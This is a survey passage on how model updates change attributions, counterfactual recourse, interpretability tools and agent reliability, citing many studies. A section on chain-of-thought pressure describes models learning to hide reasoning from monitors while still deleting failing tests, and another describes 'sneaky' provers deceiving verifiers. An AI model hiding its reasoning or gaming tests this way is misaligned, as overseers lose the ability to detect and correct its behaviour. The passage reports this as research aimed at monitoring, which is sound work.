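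Decisions about labels can have a similar effect. A defendant who stays in jail before trial has no chance to miss a court date, so the records can't show whether he would have appeared. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared several ways of handling such cases in training. The choice changed both the models' performance and how they reached their decisions, and it could matter at least as much as the type of model.

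### Why an attribution changes

An attribution may change because the updated model weighs its inputs differently, and such a change does not make the model harder to interpret. A loan applicant who is told that her savings now matter more than her income knows as much about the new model as she did about the old one. She may have good reason to complain that the bank is inconsistent, but an explanation that still named income as the main factor would be worse, because it would be false.

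The explanation method may also be unstable. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) kept each model fixed and made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 test cases, all with the same predicted label as the original. They explained every copy with several popular methods. None was completely stable, though SmoothGrad again did best. A team that sees different attributions after an update could therefore be seeing differences that the method produces even when the model hasn't changed.

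Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change if altering the input changes how the model processes it internally. They therefore divide the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the network's internal values. If both change by 10%, the ratio is 1. If the explanation changes by 10% but the internal values change by only 0.1%, the ratio is 100, which suggests that the explanation method is at fault. Likewise, a large change in an explanation after an update is more suspicious if the model has barely changed.

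The old explanation may also never have been faithful, in which case comparing it with the new one reveals nothing about the update. Researchers can test faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring inputs from the data, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy falls. When they first tried this, many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a faithful explanation can fail a test that removes a feature, retrains the model and checks whether accuracy falls. Suppose the data list each person's income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollar figure. A faithful attribution gives the dollar figure a high score and the euro figure zero. If a tester removes the dollar figure and retrains, the new model uses the euro figure instead and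 accuracy does not fall, so the dollar figure wrongly appears unimportant.

Inputs with negative scores, which count against the model's answer, cause a similar problem. A test that removes the highest-scoring inputs first leaves these in the data, where they can still help a retrained model find the right label. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring inputs and removing the rest, which should leave the model fairly accurate if the explanation is good. They also retrain only the network's final layer, so that the test stays close to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes, this was 100 times faster than full retraining.

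A developer can use two checks to narrow down why attributions differ between versions. Slightly altering the inputs while keeping the model fixed shows how much the method itself varies, and a faithfulness test on each version shows whether the explanations are worth considering. If the method passes both checks and the attributions still differ clearly, the basis for the model's predictions has probably changed. The stability scores from Meyer and colleagues can't separate these causes on their own. The plain gradient is a partial exception because it is an exact property of the model. If it changes for a given input, the model's response to small changes in that input has changed, although this may reveal little about the model's wider behaviour.

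### Auditing an update by subtracting explanations

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, use the difference between two explanations to check updates. They score each input by how much the model's score for its answer falls when a typical value replaces that input. They do this for both versions of the model and subtract the old scores from the new.

In the two-input model, if both inputs are 1 and the typical value is 0, the differences are −2 and +2. They sum to zero, which matches the unchanged output, but the total movement is 4 points. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend investigating an update if attributions move a lot and the size of the movement is only weakly related to how much the outputs change.

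Hemmat and Fatemi tried the audit on 45 updates to simple models, none of them neural networks. Large changes to a model's design, such as limiting the depth of its decision trees, generally changed the attributions most. In five updates, the ten highest-scoring inputs stayed the same and the differences in attribution matched the change in output exactly. Hemmat and Fatemi treat these as harmless changes that the audit correctly recognised.

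These five cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two versions in each were probably the same model. One update changed how many inputs a random forest considers at each step, from the square root of the total to its base-2 logarithm. With 13 inputs, both round down to 3. Three others changed only how the software searches for similar examples, which should not affect the examples it finds. The results show that the code works as intended, but not that the audit can recognise a harmless update that alters the model.

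The audit was also least reliable where attributions changed most. Attributions for random forests moved by 36 points on average, but the sum of the differences was off from the change in output by about 30 points. Replacing one input at a time can't capture effects that depend on several inputs together. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend another attribution method when the mismatch is large. They offer their cut-offs for safe and risky updates as starting points and have not yet calibrated them with human studies.

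### Counterfactual explanations that stop working

A counterfactual explanation is easier to act on than an attribution, because it states what would have to be different. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if

2 × income + savings ≥ 10,

with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant earns $40,000 and has $10,000 in savings, so her score is 9 and the bank refuses her. The smallest change that would get her the loan is another $5,000 in income. She finds a better job and reapplies, but the bank has retrained its model, which now requires

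income + 2 × savings ≥ 7.

Her score is 4.5 + 2, or 6.5, and the bank refuses her again. If she had kept her old job and saved another $5,000 instead, the new model would have approved her.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often recommended changes stop working after a model is updated. They trained a model, found a counterfactual for each person with an unfavourable result, and trained the same type of model on newer or different data. They then checked whether the new model would give a favourable result to someone who had made the recommended changes. The table gives the share of people for whom it would not, when the counterfactuals came from a method that looks for the smallest change.

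| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | School results, Jordan to Kuwait | Credit, after data corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

Counterfactuals failed for every type of model in at least one of the three settings, and higher accuracy did not prevent this. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, improved from 94% to 95.4% accuracy on the bail data, while 98% of its counterfactuals failed. The school results are less relevant to ordinary updates because a bank, for example, would rarely replace its customer data with data from another country. They also come from fewer than 130 students in each country.

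The extreme figures are less surprising given where counterfactuals lie. A method that looks for the smallest change stops just past the model's decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal. If an update moves the boundary the wrong way, it can strand almost everyone at once. For a simple model whose boundary moves by a distance δ without tilting, Rawal and colleagues calculate that

share refused = 1 − e^(−δ/*m*),

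where *m* is the average distance by which counterfactuals clear the old boundary. Suppose applicants clear an income requirement by $500 on average. If the bank raises the requirement by $500, it refuses 63% of them, and if it raises it by $1,000, it refuses 86%. The formula assumes that most people clear the boundary by a little and a few by a lot.

Changes too minor for a bank to announce can have similar effects. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on each of six datasets and generated counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks with different random seeds and another 100 with one training example removed. For the smallest-change method on German credit data, an average of 56% of counterfactuals failed with a new seed and 41% with one example removed. On Taiwanese credit data, the figures were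 78% and 30%. The highest failure rate was 94%, for another method on seizure data, and it was the same for both kinds of change.

These rates are much higher than the 16% disagreement that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of an image classifier on ordinary photographs. Ordinary cases can lie anywhere, but the smallest-change method selects points near the boundary, where retrained models disagree most. A counterfactual that fails on the new model may still have been a faithful explanation of the old one, but the applicant, encouraged by the bank, mistakenly treated it as a promise about the new model.

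### The cost of counterfactuals that last

Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that recommending a larger change makes a counterfactual less likely to fail. Black and colleagues found that this reasoning doesn't apply well to neural networks, which can have several decision boundaries, so moving an applicant further from one may bring them closer to another. In their experiments, the size of the recommended change explained at most 17% of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed, and about 5% or less in most datasets.

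Stable Neighbor Search looks near an ordinary counterfactual for a point where the model is confident and its output changes slowly as the input changes. The table compares this method with the smallest-change method when the random seed changes. Distances are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Smallest change: failures | Distance | Stable search: failures | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% | 1.33 | 7% | 3.40 |
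| Taiwanese credit | 78% | 1.56 | 4% | 3.50 |
| US home-equity loans | 43% | 0.24 | 0% | 1.71 |

The stable search prevented nearly all the failures, but applicants had to change their circumstances between two and seven times as much. The experiments covered only new seeds and single missing examples. Black and colleagues left larger updates, such as fine-tuning, to future work.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, plan for larger updates. Their method considers a range of possible changes to the model's weights and finds a recommendation *x* that minimises

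the worst loss under any of those changes + λ × cost of reaching *x*.

The loss is high when a model would refuse the applicant, and λ sets how much her effort matters compared with the risk of refusal. In the earlier loan example, the ordinary recommendation required $5,000. If the bank knew it might switch to the other formula, the smallest recommendation that satisfies both would be about $3,333 more in income and $3,333 more in savings, or $6,667 in total, which is a third more.

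The group tested the method on the original and corrected German credit data, on Californian small-business loans from different years, and on data about students from two Portuguese schools. Cost is the total size of the recommended changes and, again, can be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Ordinary: cost | Still works after update | Robust: cost | Still works after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
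| Logistic regression, credit | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Logistic regression, business loans | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Logistic regression, students | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| Neural network, credit | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Neural network, business loans | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| Neural network, students | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

The robust recommendations still worked after the update much more often than the ordinary ones, but in most cases they required changes 1.3 to 3.3 times as large. In one case, on business loans, they required smaller changes, but only because the ordinary method had not found the smallest ones. A second ordinary method found changes of size 1.50 for the same loans, though only 16% of those still worked after the update. For the neural network on credit data, only 78% of the robust recommendations worked even on the old model. The robust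 method approximates a neural network with a weighted sum around each case, and this approximation can be wrong.

The recommended changes can be much larger in other cases. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that this robust method recommended changes up to 30 times as large as those from the paper's own method, and altered at least half of a person's details. With a neural network, the average recommended change could be larger than the difference between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset, and few people could follow such advice. However, the paper's own method is designed for people who carry out a recommendation imprecisely, so its smaller changes might no longer work after the model is updated.

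How well recommendations work after an update depends heavily on which future models they are designed to work for. They fail if that range is too narrow and become impractical if it is too wide. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) describes a recent alternative that covers an approximation of the set of all models with similar accuracy. This suits retraining on the same data, but a bank whose customers change may end up with a model outside that set.

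A bank could also protect applicants from the effects of an update by honouring its stated condition for a fixed period. It would need to keep the old model, or at least a record of the condition, and would approve some loans that its new model rates as too risky.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and internal mechanisms

Researchers who study a network's internal parts face a similar problem, because their tools depend on how that particular network represents information. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that uses a network's internal values to predict something about the input, such as whether a sentence is in French. If a team retrains the network from scratch, different units may encode the language, and the old probe will probably be useless. Fine-tuning should preserve more of the original representation.

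A sparse autoencoder breaks down a network's internal values into a few directions from a large dictionary. For example, it could rewrite the values (2, 6, 2) as 2 × (1, 1, 1) + 4 × (0, 1, 0). Researchers train it to reproduce the network's values with as few directions as possible, hoping that each direction will correspond to a concept people recognise. To test an old autoencoder on an updated model, they replace the model's internal values with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

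Connor Kissane and colleagues found in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024) that autoencoders trained on a base model usually worked on the chat version, with some exceptions. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss something important. If fine-tuning adds a concept, the old autoencoder may have no direction for it, and a researcher relying on that autoencoder could overlook the change.

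A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary from both models. Each entry has one direction for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model. If the base model's direction has almost no length, the concept appears to be new. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that this conclusion is often wrong. The usual training method penalises long directions, which can shrink the base model's direction to zero even though the base model has the concept. It can also split a shared concept into two entries that each look specific to one model. The group found that many apparently new concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B also existed in the base version. Limiting the number of active entries, instead of penalising long directions, greatly reduced these errors. This method still found concepts specific to the chat model, including several related to refusing requests.

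Subtracting a model's internal values before fine-tuning from its values afterward can also reveal what the fine-tuning taught it. Minder and other colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on a narrow subject in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The differences on the first few words of unrelated text were enough to indicate the subject. Adding these differences to the model's internal values made it produce text resembling the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, so the method may work less well on the broader updates that companies usually release.

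Other studies follow a single ability through an update. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) examined how language models keep track of which object is in which box. It identified the parts of a Llama model that do this, then looked at versions fine-tuned for other purposes, including arithmetic. Largely the same parts did the task in the same way, by tracking the position of the right object in the text. The fine-tuned versions did better mainly because they handled this information more effectively. An explanation of the original model therefore remained mostly correct after the update, even though performance had improved.

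An old mechanism can also survive an update but have little influence on what the model does. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues compared a GPT-2 model before and after training it to avoid toxic language. They used a probe to find weights that promote toxic words. Training barely changed those weights, but small changes elsewhere in the network kept them from becoming active. The researchers could make the model toxic again by making those weights easier to activate. Someone who inspected only those weights would therefore have missed the effect of training, and the model's answers alone could have suggested that the toxic mechanism was gone.

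## Training models to be easier to interpret

Ordinary training rewards a model for right answers regardless of how it reaches them, which is one reason an unwanted mechanism can survive an update. Developers can instead make interpretability a target of training. They might penalise reliance on the wrong inputs, choose a design whose internal parts people can read, or reward solutions people can check. These methods usually reduce accuracy or require more computing power. A model can also score better on the interpretability target without becoming easier to interpret.

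### Penalising the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a hospital model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to be readmitted. The model learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients had done better in the hospital's records, but only because they had received better care from the start. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most, it would have given them too low a priority.

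The group's remedy is to have an expert mark the inputs that should not matter. Training then minimises

*L* = −Σ log(probability of the correct label) + λ₁ Σ *A* × (gradient)² + λ₂ Σ (weight)².

The first term is the usual loss and the last is weight decay. In the middle term, *A* is 1 if the expert marked that input as irrelevant in that example, and 0 otherwise. The gradient is how quickly the sum of the model's log probabilities over all labels changes with the input. A model that ignores the marked inputs incurs no penalty from this term.

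Suppose the model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is trained on data in which the two inputs are always equal. If the correct output is 4 when both inputs are 1, weights of 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 4 and 0 all fit perfectly. An expert then marks the second input as irrelevant. Because this model outputs a number instead of probabilities, its gradient for the second input is *w*₂. With λ₁ = 1, the three pairs of weights have penalties of 9, 1 and 0, so training favours 4 and 0. If the second input later drops to 0 while the first stays at 1, the model with weights of 1 and 3 returns 1, but the corrected model still returns 4.

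Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with a small grey square in a corner of each image. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Without the squares, it got 96% of the test images right. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored normal test accuracy.

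Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on data held back from training, but this doesn't work well here because those data often contain the same shortcut. The group recommends raising λ₁ until the middle term is about as large as the first. If λ₁ is much too high, the model does no better than guessing.

Marking irrelevant features in a small number of training examples can be enough to change which rule a network learns. In an experiment with tiny coloured images, either of two rules gave the right answer, one about the four corners and the other about three pixels at the top. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made them learn the other one. Fifty marked examples were enough if every batch of training data included some of them.

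Expert knowledge can also reduce the data needed for a new version. When the researchers marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000. But they had designed the images and knew which pixels mattered.

If nobody knows which inputs to mark, a team can train one model, mark the inputs it relied on most, train another, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, the second model already reached normal accuracy, but some later models started using the squares again. On a task with newsgroup posts about religion, test accuracy fluctuated from model to model.

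Another weakness of the penalty is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. A model could have a gradient of zero on every training example and still give a different answer if a marked input changed a lot.

### Corrections from experts

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a repeated process in which the model gives a prediction and an explanation, an expert corrects them if necessary, and the model trains again. When an expert marks part of an image as irrelevant, the system can apply a version of the penalty from Ross and colleagues. It can also add copies of the image with that part randomised and the label unchanged. This second method works for any type of model.

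Their main test involved sugar beet leaves, some with a fungal disease. A network learned to recognise the disease from hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. It was 99% accurate, although only about half the infected samples had visible symptoms. Attribution maps showed that for infected samples the network relied on the gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently from the gel under healthy leaves. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid basis for a diagnosis, so the team penalised reliance on it in every image.

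The table also includes a clothing test, where patches in the corners revealed the label during training, and a photograph test, where only the pictures of horses had a source tag.

| Task | Shortcut in the test images | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Randomised | 48% | 85% |
| Horses and other subjects | Present | 78% | 73% |
| Leaves, ordinary colour images | Present | 89% | 87% |
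| Leaves, hyperspectral | Present | 99% | 95% |
| Leaves, hyperspectral | Replaced with average background | 81% | 87% |
| Leaves, hyperspectral | Replaced with average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected models did worse when the shortcut was still available and better when it was unavailable. The last row shows the largest gain on leaves, from chance to 82%. Some of that gain may come from greater tolerance of strange-looking backgrounds, because the original network did much better with the other replacement.

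These results show a problem with counting negative flips. A drop from 99% to 95% means that at least about 4% of cases went from right to wrong, and an ordinary comparison of versions would count them as regressions. Yet the original network probably got many of those cases right only because of the gel. A team that rejected every update with new errors would keep a network that relies on this shortcut. Focal distillation, which protects the old model's right answers, would also tend to preserve the shortcut.

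On the ordinary colour images, correction did not fully stop the network from using the background, although the researchers tried various settings. This is probably because three colours contain less information about the disease than the full range of wavelengths. The researchers also simulated the exchange with the biologist by applying one rule to every image, so the experiment doesn't show how much work a real series of corrections would take. The method assumes that the explanations are faithful and that the expert is right.

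### Models built around named concepts

Marking pixels is tedious, and experts usually think in terms of concepts such as spots or feathers. A concept bottleneck model has one part that predicts such concepts from the input and another that predicts the label from the concepts. A bird model, for example, might first predict whether the bird has webbed feet and then use that to predict the species. If the model misses the webbed feet, an expert can correct that prediction and see whether the predicted species changes.

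*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts of a concept bottleneck model. A developer can train them independently, using the true concepts for the second part, train the second part on the first part's predictions, or train both together. When the second part receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, those probabilities can carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage.

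Suppose the first part gives ducks a 91% probability of webbed feet and gulls 97%. Both birds have webbed feet, so the concept can't distinguish them, but the second part can by using a cut-off at 94%. A person would read both numbers as "almost certainly webbed". If an expert correctly raises a duck's 91% to 100%, the model misclassifies it as a gull. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that leakage prevents people from reading a concept's score as the probability that the concept is present, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that it also makes corrections less dependable.

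Leakage could also make updates riskier. If a team retrains only the first part and it now gives both birds 95%, its concept predictions are as good as before, but the second part can no longer distinguish ducks from gulls.

Using only yes-or-no concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and it can lower accuracy if the chosen concepts don't contain enough information. Some designs therefore also give the second part information directly from the input, so the concepts explain only part of the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that removing such a bypass can make the model substantially worse at its task.

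*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by leakage, which is how much more information their predicted concepts carried about the label than the true concepts did. The standard design scored 0.052, two more elaborate ones scored 0.098 and 0.108, and the fourth scored 0.002. But the fourth predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so there is the least reason to think its concepts explain its answers. A developer who chose a design by leakage alone could easily pick the wrong one. The comparison used one random seed, so the exact scores may vary.

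### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. About one weight in 1,000 remained in their sparsest models, so researchers had only a few connections to trace for each unit.

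The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they fixed as many units as possible at their average values while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining units and the connections between them formed the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model was using it.

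The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later part of the network copied that record to the place where the closing mark had to go.

Another circuit decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding code. Two open brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one among ten. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the researchers could use the sparse model to find a weakness in models that are much harder to interpret.

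Making a network sparser without changing its total size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. Sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Researchers have also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

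Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They hope to build sparse models at the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and use them to study how more capable models might work. In early experiments, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with components that translated between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

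Circuit size is only an indirect measure of interpretability. The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. This makes it less likely that the three circuits were just lucky choices, although the models in this study were also small.

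### Answers that people can check

A developer can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this property legibility. Legibility differs from interpretability because a reader can verify a clear proof without knowing how the model found it.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. An update can therefore make a model more accurate while making its mistakes harder for users to catch.

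To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues paired a large model, the prover, with a verifier pre-trained with about a thousandth as much compute. The prover earns rewards for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. One sneaky solution calculates a father's age as 5 × 9 = 36. The verifier then trains on both helpful and sneaky solutions, so the prover needs subtler mistakes to deceive it in the next round.

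Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to check as solutions from the model before reinforcement learning, and more of them were correct. But accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for this method and 80% for rewarding correctness alone.

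Training became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, and solutions were accurate but hard to read when the two were the same size. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would help in both cases. Their method also needed problems with known answers, and they tested it on only one dataset.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions so that a smaller model could check them. The solver was 57.0% accurate and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained for both purposes reached only 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They acknowledge that the single model may have done badly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

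The rewriting model only has to reach the solver's answer, and its proof may use completely different reasoning. The proof can therefore help a user catch a wrong answer without showing a developer why the solver made the mistake.

### Pressure on written reasoning

A chain of thought can help developers find the cause of a mistake, but only if it is faithful. Suppose a programming model writes "I'll delete the tests that fail" and then deletes them. If a developer penalises the sentence, the model may stop writing it but keep deleting tests. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes how reinforcement learning against undesirable reasoning can teach a model to hide the reasoning without changing the behaviour. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues for the same concern.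 The written reasoning then looks better but is a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

The effect doesn't always appear, and earlier experiments gave inconsistent results. OpenAI accidentally let the chain of thought influence rewards while training some of its models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reported no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well people or other models can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid grading the chain of thought.

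Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* agrees that the evidence rules out a huge, easily measurable effect. But it argues that the influence on rewards could have been too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect yet strong enough to do serious damage.

Developers can also reward reasoning for being informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a reward based on

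log(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output over the reasoning from all attempts at the question).

If an output has a probability of 80% after the model's own reasoning and 40% on average over all attempts, the difference in log probability is log 2, or about 0.69. If the reasoning doesn't affect the output, both probabilities are 80% and the difference is zero.

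A high score shows that the reasoning predicts the output, but a model could get a high score by stating its answer early and giving no reasons. The paper's argument that monitorability cannot get worse assumes that training adds relevant information to the reasoning and never removes any. A developer would have to check this assumption for each update.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a similar objective on three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, and restored most or all of the lost informativeness. In models without this damage, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe behaviour from the reasoning. The paper recommends adding this as a separate stage after the main training, which would complement the current practice of not applying rewards to the chain of thought.

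### Finding faults with explanations

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One argument for interpretable models is that they should improve faster, because developers can see their faults and correct them in the next version. For this to work, someone has to notice the fault, identify its cause and repair it without breaking too much else.

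The pneumonia model shows why the argument is attractive. A doctor who saw that it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma would know at once that something was wrong, even if the model did well on every test. The bracket circuit is another example, although the people who found its fault were specialists studying a very small task.

People who know the right reasons for a prediction can also notice when a model's explanations are wrong. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 people a simple rule for sorting black-and-white patterns and showed them a simulated model learning it. All participants eventually saw the model predict perfectly, but some saw explanations that pointed to the wrong squares. Those explanations reduced their trust in the model.

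Judging a realistic model is harder. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) describes an image network trained on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. The network classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut. Participants looked at attribution maps and rated whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings varied widely, and they rejected this model less convincingly than models with other faults. The paper concludes that even when a method can reveal a shortcut, the people using it may not make reliable decisions.

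In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues note that explanations have often confirmed a shortcut that researchers already suspected. The methods seem to work poorly when nobody knows what to look for. A developer could therefore use attribution maps to check whether an update had removed a known shortcut, but shouldn't take normal-looking maps as evidence that there are no others.

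These two studies tested explanations added to opaque networks, which is the practice Rudin criticised, so they don't refute her position. The sugar beet experiment supports part of the argument for faster improvement, because people saw a fault, corrected it and got a model that did better without the shortcut. But that network was opaque too, so the experiment shows that finding faults is useful, not that an interpretable design is better. A direct test would have one team update an interpretable model several times while another updated an opaque model with the same data and budget. Ross, Schramowski and Gao and their colleagues did not make that comparison.

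## Reliability and interpretability across successive releases

Comparing two versions of a model shows what one update did, but researchers have to apply the same measure to many releases to find out whether reliability or interpretability improves over years of updates. Such studies can reveal a trend but not its cause, because successive releases usually differ in size, training data, training method and settings at once.

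### Fifteen models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group that divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, ran the broadest study of this kind. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two tests, GAIA and τ-bench. The group used 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench's airline customer service simulation, the agent talks to customers and changes bookings or issues refunds. The group used 26 of the simulation's 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

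The agents did every task five times under identical conditions, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allows it. They also worked from five rewordings of each task's instructions, written by GPT-4o. In another condition, the researchers gave tools a 20% chance of failing. For example, a search might return an error message, and a fragile agent might then report that there were no results instead of trying again. The researchers also changed data formats, such as the way dates were written. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

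Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models from the three companies scored similarly, so the slow progress doesn't seem specific to one company.

### The corrected consistency formula

The preprint of this study had a mistake in its consistency score. The score was meant to fall smoothly from 1, when every run of a task has the same outcome, to 0, when half the runs succeed. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results website, explains the mistake.

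If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the preprint computed

1 − sample variance / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

and replaced any negative result with 0. Sample variance estimates how much results would vary over unlimited runs, so it is slightly larger than the variance in the runs themselves. For five runs that can only pass or fail, it is always 1.25 × *p*(1 − *p*). The formula therefore gave 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, for every task on which the runs disagreed, and the score became 0. The corrected formula uses the variance in the observed runs and divides it by 0.25, the highest possible value:

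1 − *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.25 = (2*p* − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Preprint's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The preprint had, in effect, reported the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave these scores as 30% to 75%. With the corrected formula, the 15 models in the tracker score between 0.55 and 0.87. At least part of that rise comes from the formula, so the higher scores don't show that the models improved.

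With five runs, an agent still looks somewhat more consistent than it is. An agent that solves a task half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck, so its average score is 0.2. On average, the five-run score equals 0.2 plus 0.8 times the score over unlimited runs. The group accepts this bias because it wants to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate the score over a longer series.

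### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

According to Princeton HAL, the newest models are all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but their reliability has not risen nearly as fast. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The next table compares one pair of models. The GAIA scores come from Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, and the τ-bench scores come from its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

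| Measure | GAIA, GPT-5.2 | GAIA, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | τ-bench, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
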